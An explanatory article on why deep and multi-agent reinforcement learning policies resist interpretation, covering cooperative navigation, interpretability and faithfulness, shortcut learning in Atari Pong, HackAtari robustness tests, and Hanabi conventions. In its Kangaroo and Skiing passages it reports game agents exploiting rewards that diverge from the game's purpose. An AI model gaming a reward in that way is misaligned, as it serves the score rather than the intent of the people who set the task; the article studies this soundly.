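# Why deep reinforcement learning policies are black boxes when many agents learn together, and how scale trades against interpretability

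## Policies, agents and what "black box" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, guided only by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program chooses its actions with a neural network. Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning places several of these programs in one environment, where they cooperate, compete or do both. *Deep multiagent reinforcement learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) lists applications to traffic lights, autonomous driving, energy use and the strategy games StarCraft and Dota 2.

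Once trained, these networks consist of long tables of numbers, with no written reasons for their actions. Readable alternatives exist, but Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that they struggle to scale to complex tasks and to several interacting agents. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the general belief behind that argument, that more accurate models must be less interpretable, a myth, especially when the data have meaningful features. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about terminology, because "black box", "interpretable" and "explanation" each have more than one meaning in the literature.

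### One agent

An agent is a program that, at each time step, receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a reward, a single number that scores the immediate outcome. In one small task, three simulated robots moving on a flat surface have to cover three targets without bumping into one another. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) used this task under the name cooperative navigation in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, and Farama's *Simple Spread* is a public version of it.

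In that version, a robot's observation is a list of 18 numbers. Four give its own velocity and position, six give the positions of the three targets relative to the robot, four give the relative positions of the other two robots, and four belong to a communication channel. The robot has five actions: stay put, or move left, right, down or up. An episode lasts 25 steps. The team's reward at each step is the negative sum of the distances from each target to its closest robot. If those distances are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the reward is −1.7. A robot that collides with another loses a further point.

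A policy, written π, is the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. It may always give the same action for the same observation, or it may give a probability for each action. The return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Lowe and colleagues set it to 0.95, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following the policy, written Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a]. A move towards the nearest target may therefore have a lower action value than a move towards a more distant one if another robot is about to reach the nearest target anyway.

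Training starts from a network with random weights, which produces random moves. In policy gradient methods, the robots play many episodes, and after each batch the training algorithm shifts the weights so that actions with high returns become more probable in the situations where they occurred. The direction of the shift is the average of ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s, a). The first factor is the change in the weights that would make action *a* more likely in situation *s*, and the second scales that change. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate Q, and call the policy network the actor. Because training is guided only by reward, it never requires a reason for a move, and any weights that earn the same return serve equally well.

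### Several agents

With three robots, the environment responds to what all of them do at once. The standard model, the Markov game, consists of a set of states, sets of actions and observations for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state, and a reward function for each agent. The joint action is the combination of all agents' actions at one time step. Three robots with five actions each have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 joint actions. The action value now depends on what all three robots do, Q(s, a₁, a₂, a₃), so a single robot's move has no fixed value. For example, moving left onto a free target has a high value if the other two robots head elsewhere, but it causes a collision if one of them arrives at the same spot.

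The rewards in a Markov game may differ from agent to agent or even conflict. The cooperative, partly observed case is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it as one in which the whole team receives one joint reward and each agent acts only on its own observations. A solution is a set of local policies, one per agent, each of which maps that agent's history of observations and actions to its next action. The robot task becomes a Dec-POMDP when the shared distance reward has all the weight, which removes the individual collision penalty, and each robot observes only a limited number of neighbours or targets.

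History matters even in the default setting, which Farama counts as fully observable. The 18 numbers leave out the other robots' velocities, which a robot could work out only by comparing successive observations. Lowe and colleagues still used policies without memory, which react only to the current observation. Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, though they do well in simple cases. He also notes that, in general, the effort needed to find the best joint policy grows roughly as an exponential of an exponential in the worst case. In practice, researchers approximate, mostly with neural networks.

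One way to train a team is to have a single controller choose every robot's action, but it must then choose among 125 joint actions with three robots and almost ten million with ten. Another is to train each robot separately and treat its teammates as part of the environment, although their behaviour keeps changing as they learn. Centralised training with decentralised execution lies between the two. The algorithm may use information about all agents during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* calls this the dominant approach in cooperative multi-agent learning. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined it, and he counts as centralised any information that is available during training but not during execution.

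MADDPG, the algorithm of Lowe and colleagues, shows the usual arrangement. Each robot has an actor that receives that robot's 18 numbers and a critic that receives all 54 numbers from the three robots, along with their three actions. After training, only the actors run. In a two-robot version of the task, robots trained this way collided almost half as often as robots trained separately. To update a critic, the algorithm also needs the other agents' policies, or learned approximations of them. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems (2026)* points out that this requirement is specific to MADDPG's critic and doesn't apply to central critics in general.

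### Closed systems and unreadable ones

Rudin notes that people call a model a black box either because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend. Her example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is proprietary, and disclosing it would make the tool much easier to understand. She also reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts equally well, so a very simple public model might be able to replace COMPAS.

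Disclosure does not make the robots' policies understandable. The task and the algorithm are public, and anyone can train the policies and print every weight, but a reader of the printout still would not know why the second robot went left. Deep reinforcement learning policies are black boxes in the sense that people can have full access to them without understanding them. Some are also secret, which is a separate problem. The literature uses the term in a third sense that is easily confused with these two. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes "model-agnostic" methods as treating the agent as a black box, meaning that the investigator works from observed behaviour or a stand-in model and does not examine the agent's internals. An investigator can do that with any policy, including one simple enough to understand by reading it.

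A good part of the difficulty is size. The policy networks of Lowe and colleagues have two hidden layers of 64 units each. With 18 inputs and 5 actions, one robot's network has 5,701 weights and biases, with 1,216 into the first layer, 4,160 between the layers and 325 into the output. A decision tree, by contrast, is a chain of yes-or-no tests, each on a single input ("is target 2 more than 0.3 to the left?"), that ends in a leaf that specifies an action.

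| Policy for one robot | Contents | Work for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree of depth 4 | at most 15 tests and 16 leaves | at most 4 comparisons |
| Decision tree of depth 6 | at most 63 tests and 64 leaves | at most 6 comparisons |
| Network with two hidden layers of 64 units | 5,701 weights and biases | 5,568 multiplications, plus additions |

This network is tiny. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang et al., 2022) puts the networks behind most recent multi-agent breakthroughs at thousands to millions of parameters. The largest game-playing policies have many millions.

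### Three tests of interpretability

"Interpretable" had no agreed meaning when Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three properties that authors had been treating as one. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need more than fifteen hours to work out one move of one robot from its network, whereas the tree takes under a minute.

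Lipton distinguishes the total size of a model from the work needed for one output, and a model can be small enough to follow by one measure but not the other. Both are often compared with human working memory, which holds about seven items, give or take two. A full decision tree of depth 4 has 15 tests, which is over that limit, but any one decision uses only four. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs (2025)* applies both measures to reinforcement-learning policies. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making (2026)* reports that on the Atari game Seaquest, an earlier rule-based policy, NUDGE, needed 16 rules and an average of 23.56 checks per decision. The newer method needed two to four rules and at most three checks. Those counts cover only the top layer, which selects among skills, and leave out the skills themselves, which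 are neural networks. Lipton also argues that a sufficiently deep tree, despite its readable format, may be less transparent than a compact network.

His second property, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A tree for the robots passes because every test uses a named quantity, such as the distance to a target. The network's inputs also pass, but its 128 hidden units don't correspond to named quantities. A tree would fail too if its inputs were raw pixels, because the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing to a person.

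The meaning of the last property, algorithmic transparency, has changed. Lipton applied it to the learning algorithm. One can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, but deep learning offers no such guarantee. Milani and colleagues use the term for models that people can verify, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope (2026)* uses it for models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Taken literally, openness is a weak requirement, since a network with published weights arguably meets it. Verifiability is a more useful one, because a person can check every leaf of a 16-leaf tree and confirm that none sends a robot towards a neighbour that is already touching it.

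### Plausible and faithful explanations

An interpretable policy is one that a person can follow by reading the policy itself. A post-hoc explanation describes a trained policy without changing it, and may be a sentence, a picture of the inputs that mattered most, or a simpler model that imitates the policy. A simpler model can also be an interpretable policy if it controls the agents. Milani and colleagues train decision trees to imitate neural policies and then let the trees control the agents, so the trees are interpretable policies. If the networks had stayed in control and the trees had only been used to explain them, the trees would have been post-hoc explanations, and their value would have depended on how well they matched the networks. Rudin points out that an explanation model that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the user cannot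 tell when.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the decision. Lipton describes researchers who used human players' explanations to train a second model to put a reinforcement-learning agent's strategy into words. Such training rewards the model for sounding like a player, so its explanations may have little to do with how the agent chooses.

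Suppose the first robot moves left. One plausible explanation is that it is heading for the nearest free target, but the network may have learned to send it to the leftmost target every time, which works because the other two robots have learned to leave that target alone. Both accounts predict the same move in many layouts, so testing them requires running the policy in a layout where the nearest free target is on the right. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI (2026)* calls an explanation tool inherently faithful when this kind of check, running the policy itself, can show whether the tool's central statement is true or false. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness (2026)*, a study of language models, proposes a related criterion, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict behaviour on similar inputs. Asking people whether an explanation seems right is no substitute because, as Jacovi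 and Goldberg observe, people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well without describing how the model computes them. In Rudin's example, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, an explanation model could reproduce its predictions from race, which the original model never uses. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say? (2026)*, which studies robot policies that write out their reasoning before acting, distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from mechanistic faithfulness. A reader can assess behavioural faithfulness from the written reasoning alone. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the stated steps cause the action, and establishing it takes interventions inside the policy.

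Jacovi and Goldberg treat "interpretable by design" as a claim to check. They cite attention mechanisms, parts of a network that weight its inputs, which many took to be self-explanatory until later studies cast doubt on them. A small decision tree is easy to check because the path of tests is the computation. For a large network, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will ever be strictly faithful, because every simplification loses something and will be wrong on some inputs. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for each task and each region of inputs. An explanation of the robots' behavior might be accurate enough while they cross open space but fail when all three crowd around one target.

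## Why a policy learned from pixels is hard to read and to debug

In cooperative navigation, each of the 18 numbers that a robot receives has a known meaning, such as its velocity or the position of a target. A policy that learns from a screen receives only brightness values, and the network has to learn for itself which patterns in them represent the objects that matter to a player. The classic example is the network that Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2015 in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. It learned to play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, from the picture and the score. It is old and small by current standards, but researchers still use it as a baseline, and it has few enough layers to follow one at a time.

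### One decision in the Atari network

In Pong, two paddles guard the left and right edges of the screen and hit a ball back and forth. A player scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to reach 21 wins, so the final score difference lies between −21 and 21. The agent has six actions: stay, up or down, each with or without the fire button. The layer sizes below come from *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Atari games rebuilt for fast training, which uses the same network as its baseline.

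The console's picture measures 210 by 160 pixels. A preprocessing step turns it grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 and stacks the four most recent frames, because a single frame cannot show which way the ball is moving. The result is 28,224 numbers (84 × 84 × 4), and no single one represents the ball. When the ball rises a little, a different handful of numbers represents it, and those that did so before now represent background.

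The first convolutional layer slides 32 small filters over this stack. Each filter has 8 × 8 weights for each of the four frames, 256 in all. At each position, the filter multiplies its weights by the pixels beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. It moves four pixels at a time, producing a 20 × 20 grid of numbers. A person can print a filter as a small picture and guess that it responds to, say, a vertical edge. Weights in later layers don't apply directly to pixels. Each filter in the second layer has 512 weights that apply to the outputs of the first 32 filters, so to describe what it detects, a person must first describe what those 32 detect.

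The layers also limit where the network can compare distant parts of the picture. A unit in the first layer covers a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, one in the second covers 20 × 20, and one in the third covers 36 × 36. The paddles stand near opposite edges of a picture 84 pixels wide, so no unit in these three layers can compare the paddles' heights. The network can first do this in the next layer, where each of 512 units takes a weighted sum of all 3,136 outputs of the third layer. It then computes an action value for each of the six actions as a weighted sum of the 512 units, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

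| Stage | Numbers passed on | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Four grey frames | 28,224 | none |
| First convolutional layer (32 filters) | 12,800 | 8,224 |
| Second convolutional layer (64 filters) | 5,184 | 32,832 |
| Third convolutional layer (64 filters) | 3,136 | 36,928 |
| Layer of 512 units | 512 | 1,606,144 |
| One value per action | 6 | 3,078 |

The network has about 1.7 million weights and biases, and 95 per cent of them are in the layer of 512 units. This layer also discards the grid. Before it, a number's position in the grid shows roughly which part of the screen the number came from, but each of the 512 units combines information from the whole screen.

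One decision takes about 9.3 million multiplications. A person doing one every ten seconds, the rate assumed earlier for one robot's network, would need almost three years to work out a single paddle movement. The person would then have six correct action values but no explanation of why one is higher than the others.

### Why the units have no names

As with the robots, reward alone guides training, so any weights that earn the same return are equally acceptable, and no unit has to represent the ball's height.

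Suppose that *b* is the height of the ball and *p* the height of the agent's paddle, both between 0 and 1. A programmer would store each in its own variable, but training may instead produce one unit that outputs *b* + *p* and another that outputs *b* − *p* + 1. Each height is then spread over both units, though the next layer can still recover it exactly. Adding the two outputs, subtracting 1 and halving the result gives *b*. Subtracting the second output from the first, adding 1 and halving the result gives *p*. In a layer of 512 units, the mixtures can be much harder to undo.

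To measure how much agents rely on each object in a game, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) traced neurons in the last hidden layer back to the pixels in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Because these neurons capture different concepts, the researchers used as many as it took to account for 90 per cent of the output for each input, rather than looking for a single "ball neuron". But they write that how agents come to rely on particular features is poorly understood.

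Some parts of larger networks do different things in different situations. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, an agent with 250 million parameters that plays Minecraft from the screen. They examined its attention heads, the parts that determine which frames the network draws on. One head focused on particular past frames for much of an episode, then switched to the latest frame when the agent looked up to chop a log overhead. A label based on only one of these patterns would be wrong some of the time.

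Delayed rewards add a further difficulty, because the reward for an action often arrives long after it. In Pong, a point takes about 60 steps from the serve, according to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024). With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, an action at the start of the rally gets about 55 per cent of the credit for the point, whether or not it contributed. The credit given to useless actions averages out only over many rallies. An agent that moves at random needs about 2,230 steps to get its first reward, because it must hit the ball with the edge of the paddle to get it past the opponent.

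Skiing is worse, because the agent loses a few points at every step for the time it takes and learns how many gates it passed only through one large reward at the end of the run. The pixel-based agents in the same study averaged −23,004, below the −17,098 of random play. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) covers ten Atari games that require hard exploration or long-term credit assignment, and on which progress has been slow. Its agent, Wayfarer, does better on them than earlier agents trained on a single stream of experience, partly because it learns multi-step skills that speed up credit assignment.

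A delay between an action and its payoff makes the policy harder to read, because a move may be good only for what it makes possible a minute later, which the current frame does not show. Delay also affects what the policy learns, since training strengthens the policy's reliance on whatever cues were present when things went well. A cue that merely accompanies success is strengthened as much as one that causes it, as long as the two cues appear together. A cue that predicts the right action during training but is incidental to the task is called a shortcut.

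### Debugging without readable parts

A programmer who wrote a Pong player by hand would include a line such as "if the ball is above the paddle, move up". If the player had a fault, the programmer would notice it, reproduce it, find the line responsible, fix it, and check that the fix had not broken anything else. Each of these steps is harder when the policy is a network, for somewhat different reasons.

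People usually notice faults through the score, and a shortcut by definition does not lower the score during training. Someone has to suspect the fault and then build a situation that reveals it. Jucys and colleagues knew that vision models often recognise objects by incidental features, and they guessed that VPT might do the same with trees. It sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but the villagers ran off and it stopped attacking. When the researchers used invisible blocks to hold a villager in brown clothes in place and put leaves above him, the agent treated him as a tree trunk and punched him to death in roughly 30 per cent of episodes. They concede that the scene is contrived, but VPT's success at its actual task, crafting a diamond pickaxe, would never have revealed the confusion.

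Faults are hard to reproduce because Minecraft generates a new world for each episode and the program draws VPT's actions at random from probabilities the network outputs. Jucys and colleagues gave the agent enough logs at the start to make a crafting table. It opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to chop trees. This happened on the first try, before they had started recording, and they needed more than 500 further episodes to see it again. A single run is also weak evidence of what the policy tends to do. With two villagers placed at equal distances, the agent went left in about half of roughly 100 runs, went right in most of the others, and ran past both in a few.

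Even with a reliable test case, developers cannot trace a fault to a line of code in the policy. They can switch off part of the network and see whether the behaviour changes. In VPT, switching off the output of a single attention head changed the agent's actions only when it was already uncertain. When the agent stood in front of a tree, its probability of attacking was often above 99.99 per cent, and switching off any one head did not change what it did. Developers can also use importance maps, discussed in the Pong case below, to examine which parts of the picture mattered. Beylier and colleagues warn that reading such maps one frame at a time makes it easy to invent explanations.

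Fixing a mistake in the policy usually means retraining it with different data, inputs or rewards, because nobody knows which weights to edit. In a decision tree, a wrong action comes from one leaf, and the tests above that leaf define exactly which situations reach it, so changing the leaf affects only those situations. In the Atari network, each weight in the large layer can affect decisions throughout the game, so a change made for one situation may alter decisions that worked in others, and there is no list of the situations affected.

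Changing the reward has side effects, even when the agent's inputs are readable. To help an agent in Skiing, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues added a reward based on its distance to the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags, and it skied properly only after they added a second reward for speed. Its average score then rose to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human player. The new fault was easy to see because the skier stood still, but a subtler one would have required another guess and another specially built test.

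### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The best-documented fault of this kind appeared in Pong, the simplest game. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained agents with the convolutional network described above, using PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. The agents averaged 16.4 points in the current version of Pong, in which the emulator randomly repeats some actions, and 20.9 in an older version without the random repeats. The human reference score is 14.6 and random play gets −20.7, so the agents had mastered the game by the usual standard.

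The opponent in Pong is a simple program that moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which is 100 per cent for a perfect straight-line relationship, was 99.6 per cent. Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 99.5 per cent. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height almost exactly from the opponent's paddle. The paddle may even be the better cue, because the ball flickers on screen. In training, an agent that follows the opponent makes nearly the same moves and earns nearly the same reward as one that follows the ball.

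Importance maps, which colour the parts of the picture that most affect the network's output, did not reveal the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, roughly as one would expect of a competent player, who needs to see the opponent's paddle to aim the ball past the opponent. Such a map shows that the opponent's paddle affects the output, but not what the network uses it for.

The researchers then hid the opponent, which kept playing as before. The ball stayed visible, so a player who followed it could still have returned it easily. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The scores of agents trained with DQN, the 2015 algorithm of Mnih and colleagues, fell in the same way.

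An agent might fail when the opponent is hidden simply because its training never included a Pong screen with one paddle missing. The "lazy enemy" test avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. Every object looks the same as in training, and only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball is gone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports results for six kinds of pixel-based agent. Five dropped from scores between 5 and 20 to scores between −13 and −18. The sixth, trained with a method called IMPALA, dropped only from 9 to 6, so agents trained on Pong commonly, but not inevitably, learn to follow the opponent.

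Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found this fault while working on a different type of agent, not by studying the convolutional network. Their agent first turns the screen into a list of objects, then computes named relations such as the vertical distance between two of them, and finally chooses an action with a decision tree. When they followed the tree's tests for one moment in Pong, they saw that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This looked odd, so they examined how the opponent moves. They then tested the convolutional agents and found that these failed in the same way. The tree did not explain the convolutional network, but it gave the researchers a specific suspicion that they could check by experiment.

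The readable agent had the same fault as the unreadable ones: its play fell to random level when the opponent disappeared. It had still learned the shortcut, but its readable form made the shortcut visible to someone who looked and simple to repair. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which therefore could not use the opponent's position. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 for the agent with the full list, and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

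They also found a second repair, an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. It produced agents that did not rely on the opponent, and it shortened the wait for a starting agent's first winning shot from about 2,230 steps to about 820. The developer of a pixel-based agent could likewise paint over the opponent's paddle in every training frame or add the same reward, but would not know that the opponent's paddle is what needs to be painted over.

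The readable agent got its list of objects almost without error from the game's memory, so it never had to recognise a paddle in a picture. Real applications may not offer such an accurate list. When the researchers simulated a worse detector, which missed 5 per cent of objects and got positions wrong by a few pixels, neural versions of the agent learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo.

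### Failing at easier games

Pong raised the question of how many other games had hidden shortcuts. Earlier studies had tested agents on harder versions of their games, but a failure there is ambiguous, because even a player who understands the game perfectly may do worse when it gets harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore made the games easier, or changed details that should not matter. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. They took agents trained only on the original games and tested them on 32 variations of 17 games.

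The table shows selected results for three of the six methods. Each entry gives the score in the original game, followed by the score in the changed game. Scores are averaged over the middle half of the episodes so that a few extreme runs do not dominate.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
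| Boxing, player's figure coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, bricks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies held still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. DQN agents that had scored 27 scored zero when every car was stopped, even though this makes the crossing trivial. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Recolouring the bricks made little difference to most agents, but recolouring the paddle and ball left DQN and PPO agents unable to play. These agents see the screen in greyscale, so they saw the new colour as a change in brightness, and they had evidently learned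 to recognise the ball by its original shade.

Kangaroo's numbers look the most dramatic, but it is a different case. The player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learn to do that instead. When the monkeys are gone, the agents score zero, which shows that they never learned to climb. The problem was a reward that did not match the purpose of the game, rather than a misreading of the screen. A drop in score can look the same whether it comes from this problem or from a shortcut like the one in Pong, and a fix for one will not necessarily fix the other.

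To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 or 134 people online (the paper gives both figures) to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes as a test and a changed version for another 15. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it alters the maze. The paper still counts all 15 changes as simplifications, which is generous for those two. The comparison also favours the people somewhat, because they had played the original for up to half an hour before the changed version and could keep learning as they played, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. Practice may explain part of the human improvement, but not why an agent that has played for 200 million frames cannot cross an empty road.

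The results are less uniform than the paper's title suggests. IMPALA agents lost more than half their performance in 10 of the 15 games, but their average over the changed games stayed above the human reference, and in Star Gunner they scored five times as much when the enemies held still. The reason for IMPALA's resilience is still unclear. Blüml and colleagues suggest in one place that the network's architecture matters more than the training algorithm, and in another that IMPALA's training method is the likely reason. They also describe the PPO agents inconsistently, giving them the 2015 network in the main text and an IMPALA-style network in the appendix.

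Agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels did better, but only against some changes. One variant, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), blanks out the background and passes on only the shapes of the objects. In Boxing it scored 96 both before and after the player's figure turned red. When the two boxers swapped positions, it fell to −65, while ordinary PPO agents still scored 57. Removing colour from the input prevented the agent from using one shortcut, but it apparently depended on another. The decision-tree agents from the Pong study lost the least performance overall, about 20 per cent, and lost less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games, but they also failed many of the changes to gameplay.

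A follow-up from an overlapping team appeared in October 2026. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rewrote the games from scratch for *JAXtari*, which lets researchers change the rules in the source code and train an agent on 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on changed versions. Their measure compares the agent with random play in both versions:

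performance change = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_orig − R_orig)] / |S_orig − R_orig|

S is the agent's score and R is the score of random play, each measured in both the modified and the original game. A value of 0 means the modification made no difference, and −1 means the agent's score fell to that of random play. In the earlier Pong results, PPO went from 18 to −15. If random play scores −20.7 in both versions, the performance change is (5.7 − 38.7) / 38.7, or −0.85. For IMPALA, which went from 9 to 6, it is −0.10.

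On the rebuilt games, the value was negative for most changes. In several games, pixel-based agents broke when only the pictures of objects changed and the rules stayed the same. The new study thus repeats the earlier finding on independently written code, though not yet with an independent team. Its authors are also more careful in interpreting a drop. A change may alter the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes the score hard to interpret, so they recommend reporting changes of appearance, dynamics and reward separately. They also propose training on the changed games so that a cue such as the colour of the ball no longer predicts anything, which should work for any cue that someone thinks to vary.

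Some agents contain a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen next in the game and in which the agent can practise. This model seems the natural place to look for an agent's understanding of the ball, but a high score is poor evidence that it represents the game well. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports tests of the world models of five agents, frozen after training and evaluated apart from the policies. Strong players had weak models of the game, and the same gap was widespread across a standard set of 26 Atari games.

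## What other learning agents add to the opacity

The researchers understood the fault in the Pong agents only after looking at how the opponent moves. That was easy because the opponent is a short program that never changes. If the other player is also a neural network that is learning at the same time, explaining one policy requires understanding a second that is just as hard to read, even in a game with no screen and a single move.

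### A choice the game does not explain

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game to show what goes wrong in self-play, where agents train only with copies of themselves or with one fixed set of partners. Two players each pull one of ten levers, without communicating. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if both pull the same one.

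A lever's action value is its payoff multiplied by the probability that the partner pulls it. Suppose the partner's random starting weights give lever 4 a probability of 11 per cent and the other nine just under 10 per cent each. Lever 4 is then worth 0.11, the other levers that pay 1 are worth about 0.099, and the lever that pays 0.9 is worth about 0.089. Training makes the player pull lever 4 more often, which raises its value for the partner, who then pulls it more often too. This continues until both pull lever 4 every time and score 1. Another training run, with different starting weights, might end with lever 7.

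An analyst with full access to the first player's network can report that lever 4 has an action value of 1 and every other lever has a value of 0. These values are correct, but they only reflect the partner's choice of lever 4, just as the partner's values reflect the first player's choice. The players settled on lever 4 because of a small accident in the starting weights, which can't be found in the rules of the game or the finished policies. Such an arbitrary way of coordinating, which works only because the partners learned it too, is called a convention.

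If two agents trained separately have each settled on one of the nine ordinary levers, they match with probability 1/9 and average 0.11 points. They would do far better if both chose the 0.9 lever, which stands out from the rest. Yet Hu and colleagues point out that this is the only lever that methods built to maximise a team's own score would never choose.

The alternative, Other-Play, randomly renumbers the nine ordinary levers in every training episode, separately for each player. One player's lever 4 may be any of the nine for the other, so choosing it yields only 0.11 on average, while both can still recognise the 0.9 lever. In general, the method maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where J is the return and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Over 30 training runs, agents trained this way scored 0.9 with both their training partners and strangers. A person can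 work out from the rules why they choose the 0.9 lever, but could not predict a choice of lever 4 that way. The predictable choice scores a tenth of a point less than matching on lever 4. The designer also needs to know in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

### Hanabi with training partners and with strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three misplayed cards end the game. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Hints are scarce, so good players rely on conventions to read more into them than their literal content.

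Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with SAD, then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for the game, varying the random seed and the network's architecture. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. To find out why, the researchers counted how often each hint led to each response over 1,000 games. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Each reading works well between partners that trained together, but neither is visible in one player's network alone, because a hint gets its meaning only from what the partner does next.

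Agents vary in how well they play with partners they did not train with. One published self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and still scored 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed. The training method also matters. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours as in Other-Play and also trained the agents to predict which of their own cards were playable, the average score with unfamiliar partners rose to 22.07.

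Later work has nearly closed this gap. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) limits private codes by having agents interpret past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) got a better result from ordinary PPO by increasing one setting, the bonus agents receive for keeping their choices varied during training. A large bonus stops a small early preference from reinforcing itself, as it did with lever 4. After training, the agents take their most probable action. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports an agent, R3D2, that learns by self-play and does about as well with independently trained copies as with itself.

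| Training method | Players | With training partners | With strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (2020) | 2 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play and card prediction (2020) | 2 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Other-Play (tested in 2021) | 3 | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 (2021) | 3 | 22.71 | 22.50 |
| PPO, small bonus (2025) | 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| PPO, large bonus (2025) | 2 | 24.49 | 24.46 |
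| PPO, small bonus (2025) | 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| PPO, large bonus (2025) | 5 | 23.73 | 23.59 |

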